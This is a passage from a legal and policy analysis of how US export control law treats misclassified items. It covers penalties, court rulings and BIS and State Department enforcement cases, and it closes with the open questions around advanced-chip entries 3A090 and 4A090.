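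The association also proposed exempting chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. The L4's figures support this threshold, because an L4 scaled down to 10 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 540. A chip of that size would need roughly three times the L4's processing performance per transistor to reach 3A090. The main danger would be someone combining several small dies in one package, so the association offered to exclude from the exemption any die with high-bandwidth memory or an equivalent capability, such as direct connections to other dies.

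The presumption is an improvement for large chips from unknown designers, because the foundry no longer has to take their word for the performance. The case for the November 2026 amendment is weaker for small chips. The foundry could already count their transistors without trusting the designer, so removing that option does little to make the classification more accurate. The amendment does give BIS more information about the companies that order chips, but an exemption for chips below 10 billion transistors, with reports from the foundry, could provide much of the same information without delaying chips such as camera processors.

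## What the law makes of a wrong classification

An exporter that chooses the wrong ECCN may commit several violations with one shipment or make only a minor filing error. BIS can impose a civil penalty for an honest mistake, but a criminal conviction requires proof that the exporter acted wilfully, which usually means knowing that its conduct was unlawful. If the exporter disputes what the ECCN entry means, the outcome also depends on who has the authority to interpret it.

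### The possible charges

Suppose the company with the measuring machine classifies it under 2B996 when it belongs under 2B006, and ships it without a licence to a country for which 2B006 requires one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* (supplement no. 1 to part 766 of the EAR) counts three violations in a case like this, even if the mistake was inadvertent. The company exported without a licence, and it made two false statements in the export filing by giving the wrong ECCN and declaring that it needed no licence.

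A false statement made directly to BIS, for instance in a classification request, is also a violation.

If the company discovers the mistake after delivery and keeps servicing the machine, it commits a further violation by acting with knowledge of the earlier one. It can ask BIS for permission to do the work. To bring the machine back to the United States, it only has to notify the head of BIS's enforcement office.

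A wrong classification matters much less if neither the wrong code nor the correct one requires a licence for the destination, because the export itself is then lawful. In its *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), BIS lists "immaterial" filing errors as an example of minor or technical violations. If the filing error is the only violation, the company can keep dealing with the goods once it has notified the enforcement office and corrected the filing with the Census Bureau. The separate law on trade statistics sets a maximum civil penalty of $17,412 for a filing violation, according to Mohawk Global's *Adjusted Civil Penalties for 2025*.

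### Civil liability without fault

The leading case on honest mistakes arose under Commerce's rules. In 1985 Iran Air ordered three American signal generators, which engineers use to test aircraft communications equipment, from a supplier in Germany. Iran Air stated in the order that they would go on to Tehran. Invoices between the supplier's affiliates carried a warning against diverting the generators from Germany, but the invoice to Iran Air did not. The airline shipped them to Iran without the required re-export licence. Cheaper models from the same maker apparently needed no licence.

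Five years later, Commerce charged Iran Air. An administrative law judge, who hears such cases within the agency, dismissed the charge because Commerce had not shown that the airline knew it was breaking the law. He added that the mistakes would have justified a warning at most. The acting Under Secretary overruled him, fined the airline $100,000, the maximum at the time, and suspended its export privileges.

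In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the finding of liability. The statute required knowledge or wilfulness for criminal penalties but mentioned neither for civil ones, and Commerce had deleted the word "knowingly" from its own regulation in 1980. The court also held that the Under Secretary, not the administrative law judge, had final authority within the agency on questions of law. But it cancelled the penalty because the Under Secretary had given no reason for imposing the maximum for what the judge regarded as inadvertent errors.

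The court found the statute unclear and deferred to Commerce's reading under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. The end of *Chevron* probably makes little difference to exporters. In 2018 Congress replaced the statute with the Export Control Reform Act, which again provides civil penalties for "each violation" and reserves criminal penalties for wilful conduct. A court interpreting the new act without deferring to BIS would have good reason to reach the same result.

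### Maximum penalties in 2026

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Commerce raised the dollar figure from $364,992 in January 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Penalty Amounts Increased for Import, Export, FTZ, Other Violations*. Agencies normally adjust such figures for inflation every year. They could not do so for 2026 because the government shutdown prevented publication of the October 2025 price index, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026). BIS can also revoke an exporter's licences or bar it from exporting.

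The maximum penalty is twice the transaction's value for any transaction worth more than $187,237. A single server with eight H100s can be worth more than that. BIS rarely imposes the maximum, but it did in 2026, when it fined Applied Materials $252.5 million, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*.

A wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, according to *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026).

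David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, has called the current maximum fines insufficient, as Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* reports. Pending legislation could raise them, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

### How BIS sets a civil penalty

When an exporter makes a mistake, BIS can impose a fine, but it can also close the case without action or send a warning letter. Since 2022 it has also offered settlements without a fine, in which the company accepts conditions such as training and BIS suspends an order barring the company from exporting. BIS writes in its penalty guidance that many violations come from good-faith misinterpretation or simple carelessness, and that it frequently closes such cases with no action or a warning if there are no aggravating factors.

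If BIS seeks a fine, it starts with a base amount that depends on whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily and whether the director of the enforcement office considers the case "egregious", meaning particularly serious. The director looks mainly at wilfulness or recklessness, awareness of the conduct, and harm to the aims of the controls.

Suppose the company sold four of the measuring machines in separate shipments worth $200,000 each. The statutory maximum is $400,000 per violation, since twice the value of a shipment is more than $374,474. If BIS charges one violation per shipment, the upper limits for the base amount are as follows.

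| | The company disclosed | BIS found out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | $100,000 per shipment, $400,000 in total | $200,000 per shipment, $800,000 in total |
| Egregious | $200,000 per shipment, $800,000 in total | $400,000 per shipment, $1.6 million in total |

BIS then adjusts the base amount. Mitigating factors include prompt corrective action, exceptional cooperation and the likelihood that BIS would have granted a licence. A good compliance programme also helps. BIS takes into account when several violations come from one mistake, and its guidance gives misclassification as an example.

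If the company misread how 2B006 expresses measuring error, recorded its reasoning, found the mistake in an audit and disclosed it, the base penalty would be at most $400,000. BIS might well reduce that substantially or send only a warning letter. If an engineer had told the export manager that the code was wrong and the manager shipped the machines anyway, BIS could treat the case as egregious and refer it to the Justice Department for prosecution.

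The company also has a strong incentive to settle. In settlements reached before a case goes to an administrative law judge, BIS generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction. If the company contests the case, BIS can charge all three violations for each shipment, for a theoretical maximum penalty of $4.8 million (12 violations at $400,000 each). A company with a reasonable interpretation of an unclear entry may therefore settle instead of defending it, which leaves fewer decisions to guide other exporters.

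### The changes of September 2024

Until September 2024, BIS capped the base amount for a violation that was not egregious at $125,000 if the company disclosed it and $250,000 if it did not. BIS thought these caps were too low to deter companies making very large sales. A company that disclosed an unlawful $100 million transaction faced a base amount of no more than $125,000 under the old rules, and the limit for the same transaction is now $50 million.

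The change is less severe for smaller sales. The old guidance rounded transaction values up to set brackets, so an undisclosed $200,000 shipment had a base amount of $250,000, whereas the new limit is $200,000. BIS also removed fixed percentage discounts, such as up to 25% for a first violation, because it thought companies had come to expect them regardless of other facts.

A company that discovers a significant violation and deliberately does not disclose it may now face a higher penalty. Previously, it lost only the discount for disclosure. The new factor applies to violations a company has uncovered, so it could discourage some from reviewing old classifications. But a company that ignores clear warning signs risks a finding of recklessness, which is also an aggravating factor.

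When BIS added non-disclosure as Factor D, it failed to update the passage on egregious cases, which still describes Factor D as "individual characteristics", its old subject. So it is unclear whether BIS means to give non-disclosure substantial weight when it decides whether a case is egregious.

BIS also created two disclosure procedures. For a minor or technical violation, a company can send a short report, which can combine several violations from the same quarter. BIS generally closes these cases within 60 days. For a significant violation, the company notifies BIS as soon as possible and normally has 180 days to submit a full account. A company that is unsure which procedure applies should use the one for significant violations.

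Disclosing a violation to BIS does not by itself rule out criminal prosecution. Since March 2026 the Justice Department has had its own policy of generally not prosecuting companies that disclose voluntarily, cooperate fully and correct the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. A company that disclosed because press coverage was imminent did not qualify and had to pay to resolve its case, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First "Near-Miss" Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026).

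### Lachman and the meaning of "specially designed"

Courts have had more opportunity in criminal cases to decide what an entry means and who must prove that a product belongs in it. *United States v. Lachman*, which arose under Commerce's rules, concerned a control panel for a hot isostatic press. The press applies equal pressure to a material from all directions and can make carbon material suitable for rocket parts. In 1988 Commerce restricted exports of presses with a chamber at least five inches wide and of control equipment "specially designed" for them.

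Walter Lachman's company, Fiber Materials, had agreed to supply an 18-inch press to an Indian defence laboratory but could not get a British export licence. In January 1987 the parties changed the order to a 4.9-inch press, just below the limit. On the same day, the company's president signed a letter promising that the control panel would have extra capacity for a larger press. The company shipped a panel with controllers for five heating zones, although the small press had only two. In 1991 its engineers connected the panel to a larger press made in Europe.

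In 1995, a jury convicted Lachman, along with the company's president and two companies. The defendants later found minutes of a 1975 meeting of the international group that coordinated Western export controls, where American delegates had said that "specially designed" meant equipment "used solely for a particular purpose". Under that reading, the entry would not have covered the panel, which could also run the small press. In 2003, the trial judge ruled that the term was unconstitutionally vague and acquitted the defendants.

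The First Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Lachman* (2004). It relied on dictionaries and the statute's purpose to decide that a device was specially designed for a controlled press if its makers intended it for such a press and it was capable of that use, even if it had other uses. The court gave no weight to unpublished minutes or to officials' informal remarks at industry seminars. It also rejected the vagueness argument, partly because sophisticated businesses could ask Commerce for an interpretation.

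The defendants later argued that the new documents supported a good-faith defence. In *United States v. Lachman* (2008), the First Circuit explained that a sincere belief can defeat a charge of wilfulness even if it is mistaken. But neither Lachman nor the company's president had claimed at trial to hold such a belief when they shipped the panel. The jury could also consider that Lachman "could easily have sought a ruling" and had not done so because he expected a negative answer. He received a $250,000 fine and three years' probation, with the first year in home detention.

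BIS has since adopted a detailed definition of "specially designed", so the court's definition no longer decides new cases. The ruling still shows that an exporter cannot safely rely on what an official said informally about an entry. A memorandum written when the company classified the item is much more useful, because it can show what the company believed.

### Pulungan and the unpublished determination

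*United States v. Pulungan* arose under the arms export rules. In 2007 Doli Pulungan tried to send 100 Leupold riflescopes to Indonesia through Saudi Arabia. He hid the destination because he thought the United States had an arms embargo on Indonesia, but the embargo had ended two years earlier. Prosecutors charged him with trying to export defence articles without a licence. The Munitions List covered riflescopes "manufactured to military specifications", and the State Department had told Leupold in 2003 that this model was included, but had not told the public.

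At trial, a State Department official testified to the determination but would not identify the specifications or explain the reasoning. The judge told the jury that the scope was a defence article as a matter of law. The jury convicted Pulungan, and the judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison.

In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), Chief Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit compared an unexplained official decision kept in a desk drawer until a criminal trial to the methods of totalitarian governments. The prosecution had to prove that the scope met the description on the list. But the court reversed the conviction on a narrower ground, because even if the scope was a defence article, the evidence did not show that Pulungan knew this or knew that he needed a licence. His mistaken belief that an embargo was still in force was not enough. Neither was a retailer's notice that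 it could not export the scope, since Amazon used similar notices for chocolate.

This is encouraging for a reseller that guessed wrong without knowing about a manufacturer's private ruling. BIS classifications are confidential too, so the same problem could arise under Commerce's rules. But the government had conceded that it must prove knowledge of the legal rules, and the court did not decide whether that concession was correct. Other defendants have had less success:

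- In 2014 another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, decided *United States v. Bishop*, also under the arms rules. As McGuireWoods (2014) explains, a person who knows that an export is illegal can act wilfully without knowing that the item is on a particular list.
- In *United States v. Dobek*, another arms case, the defendant had certified that he understood the products were controlled. The Seventh Circuit called the evidence of wilfulness overwhelming, according to Justia's *International Trade Opinion Summaries*.

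### Wu and the determination made after export

*United States v. Wu* involved both sets of rules. Zhen Zhou Wu and his former wife, Yufeng Wei, ran a business that bought American electronic parts for customers in China. Wei always declared in the export filings that no licence was required. Prosecutors charged them under the arms rules for shipping phase shifters in 2006. Phase shifters adjust the timing of radio waves. Other charges concerned electronic converters on the Commerce Control List.

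Even the government was divided over the status of the phase shifters. Federal Tax Crimes' *First Circuit Decides NonTax Criminal Case* (2013), a legal blog post that quotes the opinion, reports that Commerce had classified them as dual-use goods in 2002. When Wu and Wei shipped them, the government had not officially determined that they belonged on the Munitions List.

In *United States v. Wu* (2013), the First Circuit rejected the argument that the Munitions List was unconstitutionally vague. But it vacated both defendants' convictions on the two phase-shifter counts because the trial judge had not let the jury decide whether the parts fitted the list's description, which was an element of the offence. The State Department's later determination on that question was not conclusive.

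The convictions for the converters stood. The defendants could hardly claim to be careful exporters who had misread an entry, because suppliers had repeatedly told the business that it needed licences and it had never applied for one. Wei had suggested putting a different part number on shipping documents, and Wu told an employee who raised concerns, "I'm not afraid to go to jail." A judge later reduced Wu's prison sentence from 97 months to 84, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced for Illegally Exporting Military Electronics Components*.

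The jury's role in *Wu* comes from the constitutional right to a jury trial, so the same reasoning should apply when prosecutors rely on a Commerce classification made after the export. That right does not help an exporter in a BIS civil case, which goes before an administrative law judge. Even if the judge accepts the exporter's reading of an entry, the Under Secretary can overrule the decision on the law, as happened in Iran Air's case. Honest exporters therefore have less protection in civil cases, which they are more likely to face than criminal ones.

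### Whether the exporter could have asked

The fairness objection to strict liability is strongest when an entry is unclear, as 3A090 was before BIS replaced its first formula. A company that chose the wrong reading of that formula in good faith could still have owed a civil penalty.

The usual reply, which the First Circuit accepted in *Lachman*, is that the exporter could have asked Commerce for a classification. This is a good answer to an exporter who doesn't ask because he expects an unfavourable ruling. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to investigate their products, whereas requiring knowledge in civil cases would favour companies that avoided consulting their engineers.

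The reply is less convincing when BIS routinely misses its deadline for answering classification requests. The exporter can still wait or apply for a licence, but either way the government's delay burdens a company whose product may not need a licence.

BIS can be lenient and send only a warning letter, but an exporter has no right to one. A fairer policy would be for BIS to promise not to fine a company for a documented and reasonable reading of an unclear entry, if the company had given BIS accurate specifications and BIS had missed its deadline. BIS could still require a licence for later shipments, and the promise would not protect a company that concealed facts or ignored a clear technical limit.

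## Enforcement cases over classification

Few of the penalties BIS has published are for choosing the wrong ECCN. In the better-known cases, a company sold a correctly classified product without the licence it needed for that customer, misled the officials who were classifying the product, or wrongly decided that the EAR did not apply.

BIS sets out its allegations in charging letters and orders. All the companies in the table settled, so no judge ruled on the allegations. FLIR Systems and Teledyne FLIR admitted the conduct, while Wind River neither admitted nor denied it.

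| Company, year and product | Company's position | Official position | Exports at issue | Penalty | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind River (2014), encryption software | 5D002 | 5D002 | 55, worth $3.0 million | $750,000 | Yes |
| FLIR Systems (2021), thermal sensor | Subject to the EAR | Subject to the EAR, 6A002.a.3.f | None charged | $307,922 | Yes |
| Photonics (2021), lasers | EAR99 | 6A005.b.6.b | 25 lasers exported and 8 attempted, value not given | $350,000 | None mentioned |
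| Seagate (2023), hard drives | Not subject to the EAR | Subject to the EAR | More than 7.4 million drives, worth $1.1 billion | $300 million | None mentioned |
| Applied Materials (2026), chipmaking machines | Foreign-made | US-origin, 3B991 | 56 exports or attempts, worth $126 million | $252.5 million | None mentioned |
| Teledyne FLIR (2026), thermal cameras | Not subject to the EAR | Subject to the EAR, 6A003.b.4.b | 9 from Sweden, value not given | $1 million, including other violations | Yes, for at least 17 of 19 violations |

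### Lasers exported as EAR99

The clearest public example of misclassification involves Photonics Industries, a laser manufacturer on Long Island, New York. In December 2014 it sent 25 picosecond lasers, which produce pulses lasting trillionths of a second, to China in three shipments and labelled them EAR99. According to BIS's *Charging Letter* (2021), they belonged under 6A005.b.6.b, which BIS controls for national security reasons, so Photonics needed a licence. The company tried to export eight more on 30 December.

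Photonics had classified the lasers itself without asking BIS for a ruling. BIS wrote that the company had "purportedly mistakenly" chosen EAR99, but did not explain which technical limit it had missed or whether anyone had compared the laser with the entry. Another laser maker could learn from the case that this model was not EAR99, but not how to avoid the same mistake.

The mistake may not have been entirely innocent. Photonics knew the lasers were going to Shenzhen but had its freight forwarder declare Hong Kong as the destination, which it said the customer had requested. A company that believed its lasers were EAR99 would have had little reason of its own to hide where they were going, though it might have agreed to the customer's request without thinking. The false destination made it harder for officials to see that controlled lasers were going to mainland China.

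The fifth charge concerned a different laser, which Photonics had correctly classified as EAR99. In May 2016, when the company already knew BIS was investigating the earlier shipments, it sent this laser to Sichuan University without a licence. The university had been on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements, since 2012. Its entry required a licence for everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods. Photonics still had no programme for checking foreign customers against the list.

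The company paid $350,000, according to Baker Botts' *Product Misclassification Results In Laser Manufacturer Settling With BIS*. The law firm describes misclassification as the main cause of the violations. The flat maximum at the time was $311,562 per violation, so the maximum penalty for the five charges was at least $1.56 million. BIS charged one violation for each shipment and did not charge the false filings separately.

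### Correct codes and unlawful exports

In its *Order Relating to Wind River Systems, Inc*, BIS did not allege that Wind River, a California software company that Intel then owned, had used the wrong ECCN. Lawyers nevertheless sometimes treat the case as a warning about encryption classification. For example, Goodwin Procter's *Software Companies Now on Notice* (2014) advised software companies to re-examine their classifications after the settlement.

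Wind River had self-classified most of the products under 5D002 and treated them as "restricted" under Licence Exception ENC, according to Export Law Blog's *Intel Sub Fined for Encryption Exports* (2014). It therefore needed a licence to supply government customers outside a list of favoured countries. Between 2008 and 2011, it made 51 unlicensed exports, worth $2.98 million, to government customers in China, Hong Kong, Russia, Israel, South Africa and South Korea. Another four, worth $27,759 in total, went to Chinese organisations on the Entity List.

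BIS did not explain how this happened. The blog's author, the lawyer Clif Burns, suspected that Wind River had not realised that some of its customers counted as government bodies. The definition included "governmental corporations" that made or distributed certain military items, and Burns complained that it did not say how much state ownership or control made a corporation governmental. His theory fits BIS's advice in *Intel Subsidiary Agrees to $750,000 Penalty for Unauthorized Encryption Exports* (2014) to know one's customers and check that they are eligible before using a licence exception. An exporter of restricted encryption therefore has to work out whether its customers count as government bodies, as well as classify its software.

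Wind River disclosed the exports in April 2012. Goodwin Procter wrote that companies that disclosed encryption violations had usually received only a warning letter. The firm believed that Wind River's penalty was BIS's first for unlicensed encryption exports that did not involve a comprehensively sanctioned country. David Mills, then head of export enforcement, said he had approved a penalty because the violations went on for several years. The $750,000 penalty was about a quarter of the value of the exports and far below the maximum of at least $13.75 million for 55 violations. BIS said the disclosure had significantly reduced the penalty.

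Some people know an item's correct classification and conceal it. *Don't Let This Happen to You!*, BIS's digest of enforcement cases, last updated in November 2024 (BIS, 2024), includes the case of Timothy Gormley, who worked for Amplifier Research Corporation, a Pennsylvania maker of amplifiers with military uses. He altered invoices and shipping documents to conceal the amplifiers' classification and ship them without licences, according to an account of the digest by Shipping Solutions, an export software company. In 2013 a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. Keeping accurate classification records does little to prevent such violations if one employee can change the shipping documents without anyone checking them.

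### Misleading officials about a thermal sensor

FLIR Systems, an Oregon maker of thermal cameras, had to pay a penalty for how it obtained the classification it wanted for an uncooled focal plane array, the grid of heat-sensitive detectors at the core of a thermal camera. Until then, the government had generally treated such arrays as military items under the State Department's arms export rules, but FLIR wanted its array to come under the EAR.

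Officials worried that a buyer could remove the array from a commercial product and use it in a weapon sight. FLIR answered that it had developed a "handshake" between the array and the electronics of its own cameras, and that the array would be "effectively useless" without them. In October 2013, BIS asked the company to verify that the array could work only with those electronics, and a senior member of FLIR's compliance staff confirmed this. But as FLIR admitted in BIS's *Settlement Agreement* (2021), it never developed a working handshake, and it later sold cameras without one.

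FLIR also misled officials about the array's market. It told the State Department in its April 2013 request that it had designed the array specifically for commercial smartphones, and it described its "commercial-only focus". But FLIR had been considering other products in internal presentations since December 2012. In September 2013, while officials were still reviewing the request, FLIR took a pre-production camera containing the array to a defence trade show in London, where it worked with a Norwegian defence customer. The State Department decided in December 2013 that the array was subject to the EAR, and Commerce placed it under 6A002.a.3.f. FLIR's first sale of cameras with the array was to the Norwegian customer, for small reconnaissance drones.

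FLIR disclosed the inaccurate statements several years later. In December 2018 the government upheld both the jurisdiction decision and the ECCN, although it still had concerns about what FLIR had told it. An accurate request might therefore have succeeded too, but it is hard to be sure because the sensor had already been on the market for years when officials reviewed it in 2018.

BIS charged FLIR with two misrepresentations but not with any unlawful exports. The penalty of $307,922 was the maximum for a single violation in 2020. FLIR also had to carry out two audits of its export compliance. The rule it broke prohibits false statements and also requires a company to correct earlier statements that are no longer true. If a company tells BIS in good faith that a product will have a safety feature and later drops the feature, it must notify BIS in writing immediately.

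### Thermal cameras and the 25% test

FLIR used a method that understated the share of controlled US content in cameras it assembled in Sweden. A foreign-made product sent to China is generally subject to the EAR if such content makes up more than 25% of its value. Based on its low figure, FLIR concluded that some of the cameras were outside the EAR. It made nine shipments to China in 2017 and 2018 without the required licences, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC*. Teledyne bought the company in 2021 and settled the case in February 2026.

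Some of the Swedish cameras contained a US kit made up of a focal plane array, an electronics board and the parts that held them together. FLIR exported the kit under 6A003.b.4, as a camera, but counted only the value of the array when it applied the 25% test. Suppose the finished Swedish camera was worth $4,000, the kit $1,300 and the array $900. Counting only the array would give 22.5% and put the camera outside the EAR. The correct calculation would use the whole kit and give 32.5%.

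FLIR undervalued its camera cores for a similar reason. It exported some cores with a lens attached but excluded the lens from the calculation because a lens shipped on its own would be EAR99. BIS required FLIR to value the core and lens as one product. An exporter that classifies each component correctly can still get this test wrong if it doesn't first work out what the whole item is.

BIS treated a third calculation much more severely, as evasion. In 2018 FLIR and a Chinese drone manufacturer worked together on the Zenmuse XT2, a drone camera made in Europe. They negotiated a "market collaboration fee" designed partly to raise the price of the finished product and so push the US share below 25%. In the example above, raising the price from $4,000 to $5,200 would lower the $1,300 kit's share to exactly 25%, just low enough to escape the rule. BIS objected that the price with the fee did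 not reflect the camera's fair market value.

The other nine charges were not about classification or US content. FLIR's Shanghai affiliate had not kept records of demonstrations of a $1,000 camera, although its licence required it to. In 2024 another affiliate made eight exports to a Hong Kong address on the Entity List. In June of that year BIS had begun listing addresses without company names, and the affiliate's screening software did not flag the address until February 2025.

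FLIR found the undervaluation during a classification review in 2018 and disclosed it, and Teledyne disclosed the shipments to the Hong Kong address. BIS's order mentions disclosure only for these 17 violations, not for the fee or the missing records, but Crowell & Moring, a law firm, reports that the company disclosed all 19. The statutory maximum for 19 violations was at least roughly $7.1 million, so the $1 million penalty was at most about a seventh of it. BIS did not divide the penalty among the charges, so it is unknown how much was for the honest miscalculation.

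### Seagate and Applied Materials

Seagate and Applied Materials received the two largest penalties in the table. Each misjudged whether a product was subject to the EAR, rather than its ECCN, and kept supplying a Chinese company on the Entity List. Exporters normally make that judgment themselves too, before they look for an ECCN.

In August 2020 BIS extended the EAR to more foreign-made products for Huawei if they were made with certain US technology or with equipment based on it. The other two large hard-drive makers stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate continued for about a year and told investors that its drives were not subject to the EAR. BIS alleged that Seagate had considered only the last stage of production, when the rule required it to consider the whole process, including earlier stages that used controlled equipment. In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, about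 27% of the value of the sales and 14% of the legal maximum.

Applied Materials, an American maker of chip factory equipment, partly built ion implanters in the United States, then had its South Korean subsidiary finish and test them before sending them to SMIC, China's largest foundry. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. According to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026), the company relied on its belief that the Korean work was a "substantial transformation", which would make the finished machines foreign-made and possibly outside the EAR.

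Customs officials use substantial transformation to decide a product's country of origin, but BIS rejected that test for export controls. The company had started production in the United States and shipped most of the necessary parts from there, so the machines remained US-origin goods. Nobody seems to have disputed their ECCN, 3B991. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, and from then on suppliers needed a licence to send SMIC anything subject to the EAR. BIS had sent an "is informed" letter earlier in 2020, which probably explains why the alleged violations began in November, before the listing.

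Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$252 million penalty highlights consequences of misunderstanding regulations* attributes Applied Materials' conduct to confusion between customs and export rules, and the settlement refers to an incorrect conclusion. Arnold & Porter, however, write that BIS cited evidence of active evasion after the letter. The company had applied for licences, so it knew that direct exports to SMIC needed them, and it sped up the move to Korean assembly while it waited. The two explanations are compatible, because the company could have believed its theory and also found it convenient.

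The penalty, which Mondaq puts at $252,500,300, was the legal maximum of twice the value of the transactions. BIS also imposed a three-year export ban, suspended as long as the company complies with the settlement. According to BIS, the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work at the company. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without taking action.

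Wrongly concluding that the EAR don't apply can do more damage than choosing the wrong ECCN, because the company then has no reason to check the ECCN's licence requirements or whether the customer is on the Entity List. A shipment from South Korea to China needs no US export filing, so American officials have no declared ECCN to question. When hundreds of millions of dollars of sales depend on an untested reading of the rules, the sensible course is to ask BIS for an advisory opinion and hold the shipments until it answers.

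### Two cases under the arms export rules

The State Department has penalised companies for treating military items as commercial. Keysight Technologies, a Californian maker of electronic test equipment, sold software that simulates signals from several radars and similar emitters at once. Keysight classified the software under the EAR and exported it to 17 countries, including China and Russia. The State Department questioned the classification and eventually decided that the software belonged on the Munitions List. In 2021 Keysight agreed to pay $6.6 million. The department suspended part of that penalty so that the company could spend the money on compliance.

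The aerospace company RTX, formerly Raytheon Technologies, settled a much larger case in August 2024. The State Department alleged 750 violations, some of which arose because the company had not correctly determined which rules covered its products and technical data. Others involved conduct such as employees carrying laptops with controlled data into prohibited countries. RTX had voluntarily disclosed all of the violations. The penalty was $200 million, but the department suspended half on the condition that RTX spend it on compliance.

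The Keysight case is closer to an ordinary classification dispute than the Photonics case, because it was about how to read a list entry for a product with both commercial and military customers. Its penalty was almost 19 times as large. The figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a mistake about which agency controls a product can cost far more than a wrong code within the EAR.

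### Why the penalties differ so much

More serious errors do not always bring larger penalties. In 2021, FLIR paid less for misleading the government than Photonics paid a month later for what may have been a mistake. However, FLIR had disclosed its conduct, and BIS charged it with two violations, neither of them an unlawful export, while Photonics faced five charges. FLIR paid about $154,000 per charge and Photonics paid $70,000.

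The value of the sales had a much greater effect on the penalties. Seagate's penalty was 400 times Wind River's, but both companies paid roughly a quarter of the value of their exports, even though only Wind River is known to have disclosed. Disclosure may still have made a difference, because BIS could have penalised Wind River much more heavily relative to its sales. The flat maximum per violation was high compared with Wind River's average sale of about $55,000.

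BIS settled the Wind River, FLIR Systems, Photonics and Seagate cases before it changed its penalty guidelines in September 2024, so a company that makes a similar mistake now could face a different result. The published cases are also a poor guide to how BIS usually treats honest errors, because it often closes cases involving such errors without a fine. BIS may have fined Photonics mainly because of the false destination and the later sale to Sichuan University.

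### Enforcement under 3A090 and 4A090

As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have publicly penalised any chipmaker or server maker for misclassifying a product under 3A090 or 4A090. The public cases about advanced chips concern where the chips went. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in November that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. A smuggler may put a false code on the paperwork to hide a controlled chip, but that is not a disagreement about what 3A090 covers. The reported investigation of TSMC has not led to an announced penalty either.

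This might mean that companies are classifying their chips correctly, which is plausible for the best-known products. A chip as far above the limits as the H100 is hard to misclassify by accident, and large designers such as Nvidia and AMD have specialist staff and regular contact with BIS. A server maker that buys an H100 and asks Nvidia for the chip's classification code should also get the right one.

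But the lack of penalties is weak evidence about less familiar products, partly because enforcement is slow. BIS settled with Applied Materials about three and a half years after the last shipment, and with Photonics more than six years after it tried to export the last eight lasers. The current test for 3A090 took effect in November 2023. If a server maker shipped a machine under an outdated code that month, a settlement might not appear until mid-2027 at the pace of the Applied Materials case, or 2030 at the pace of the Photonics case.

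BIS may also have dealt with some mistakes in private. A company that forgot to add ".z" to the description of a few servers could have disclosed the error and received a warning letter, and the public would not normally hear about it. BIS may never have found out about other mistakes. If a company declared a server as 5A992.c when it should have been 5A992.z, an official could not tell from the code alone. A wrong die area for a chip near the performance density limit would be even harder to spot.

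No published settlement explains whether a reseller's advertising can turn a gaming card into a data-centre chip, or how BIS would treat a company that relied on a designer's incorrect die area, so honest exporters have to work from the regulation and BIS's FAQs. If BIS does penalise such an error, it would help other companies by stating in the charging letter which limit the exporter misread and showing the correct calculation, which it did for FLIR's cameras but not for Photonics' lasers.
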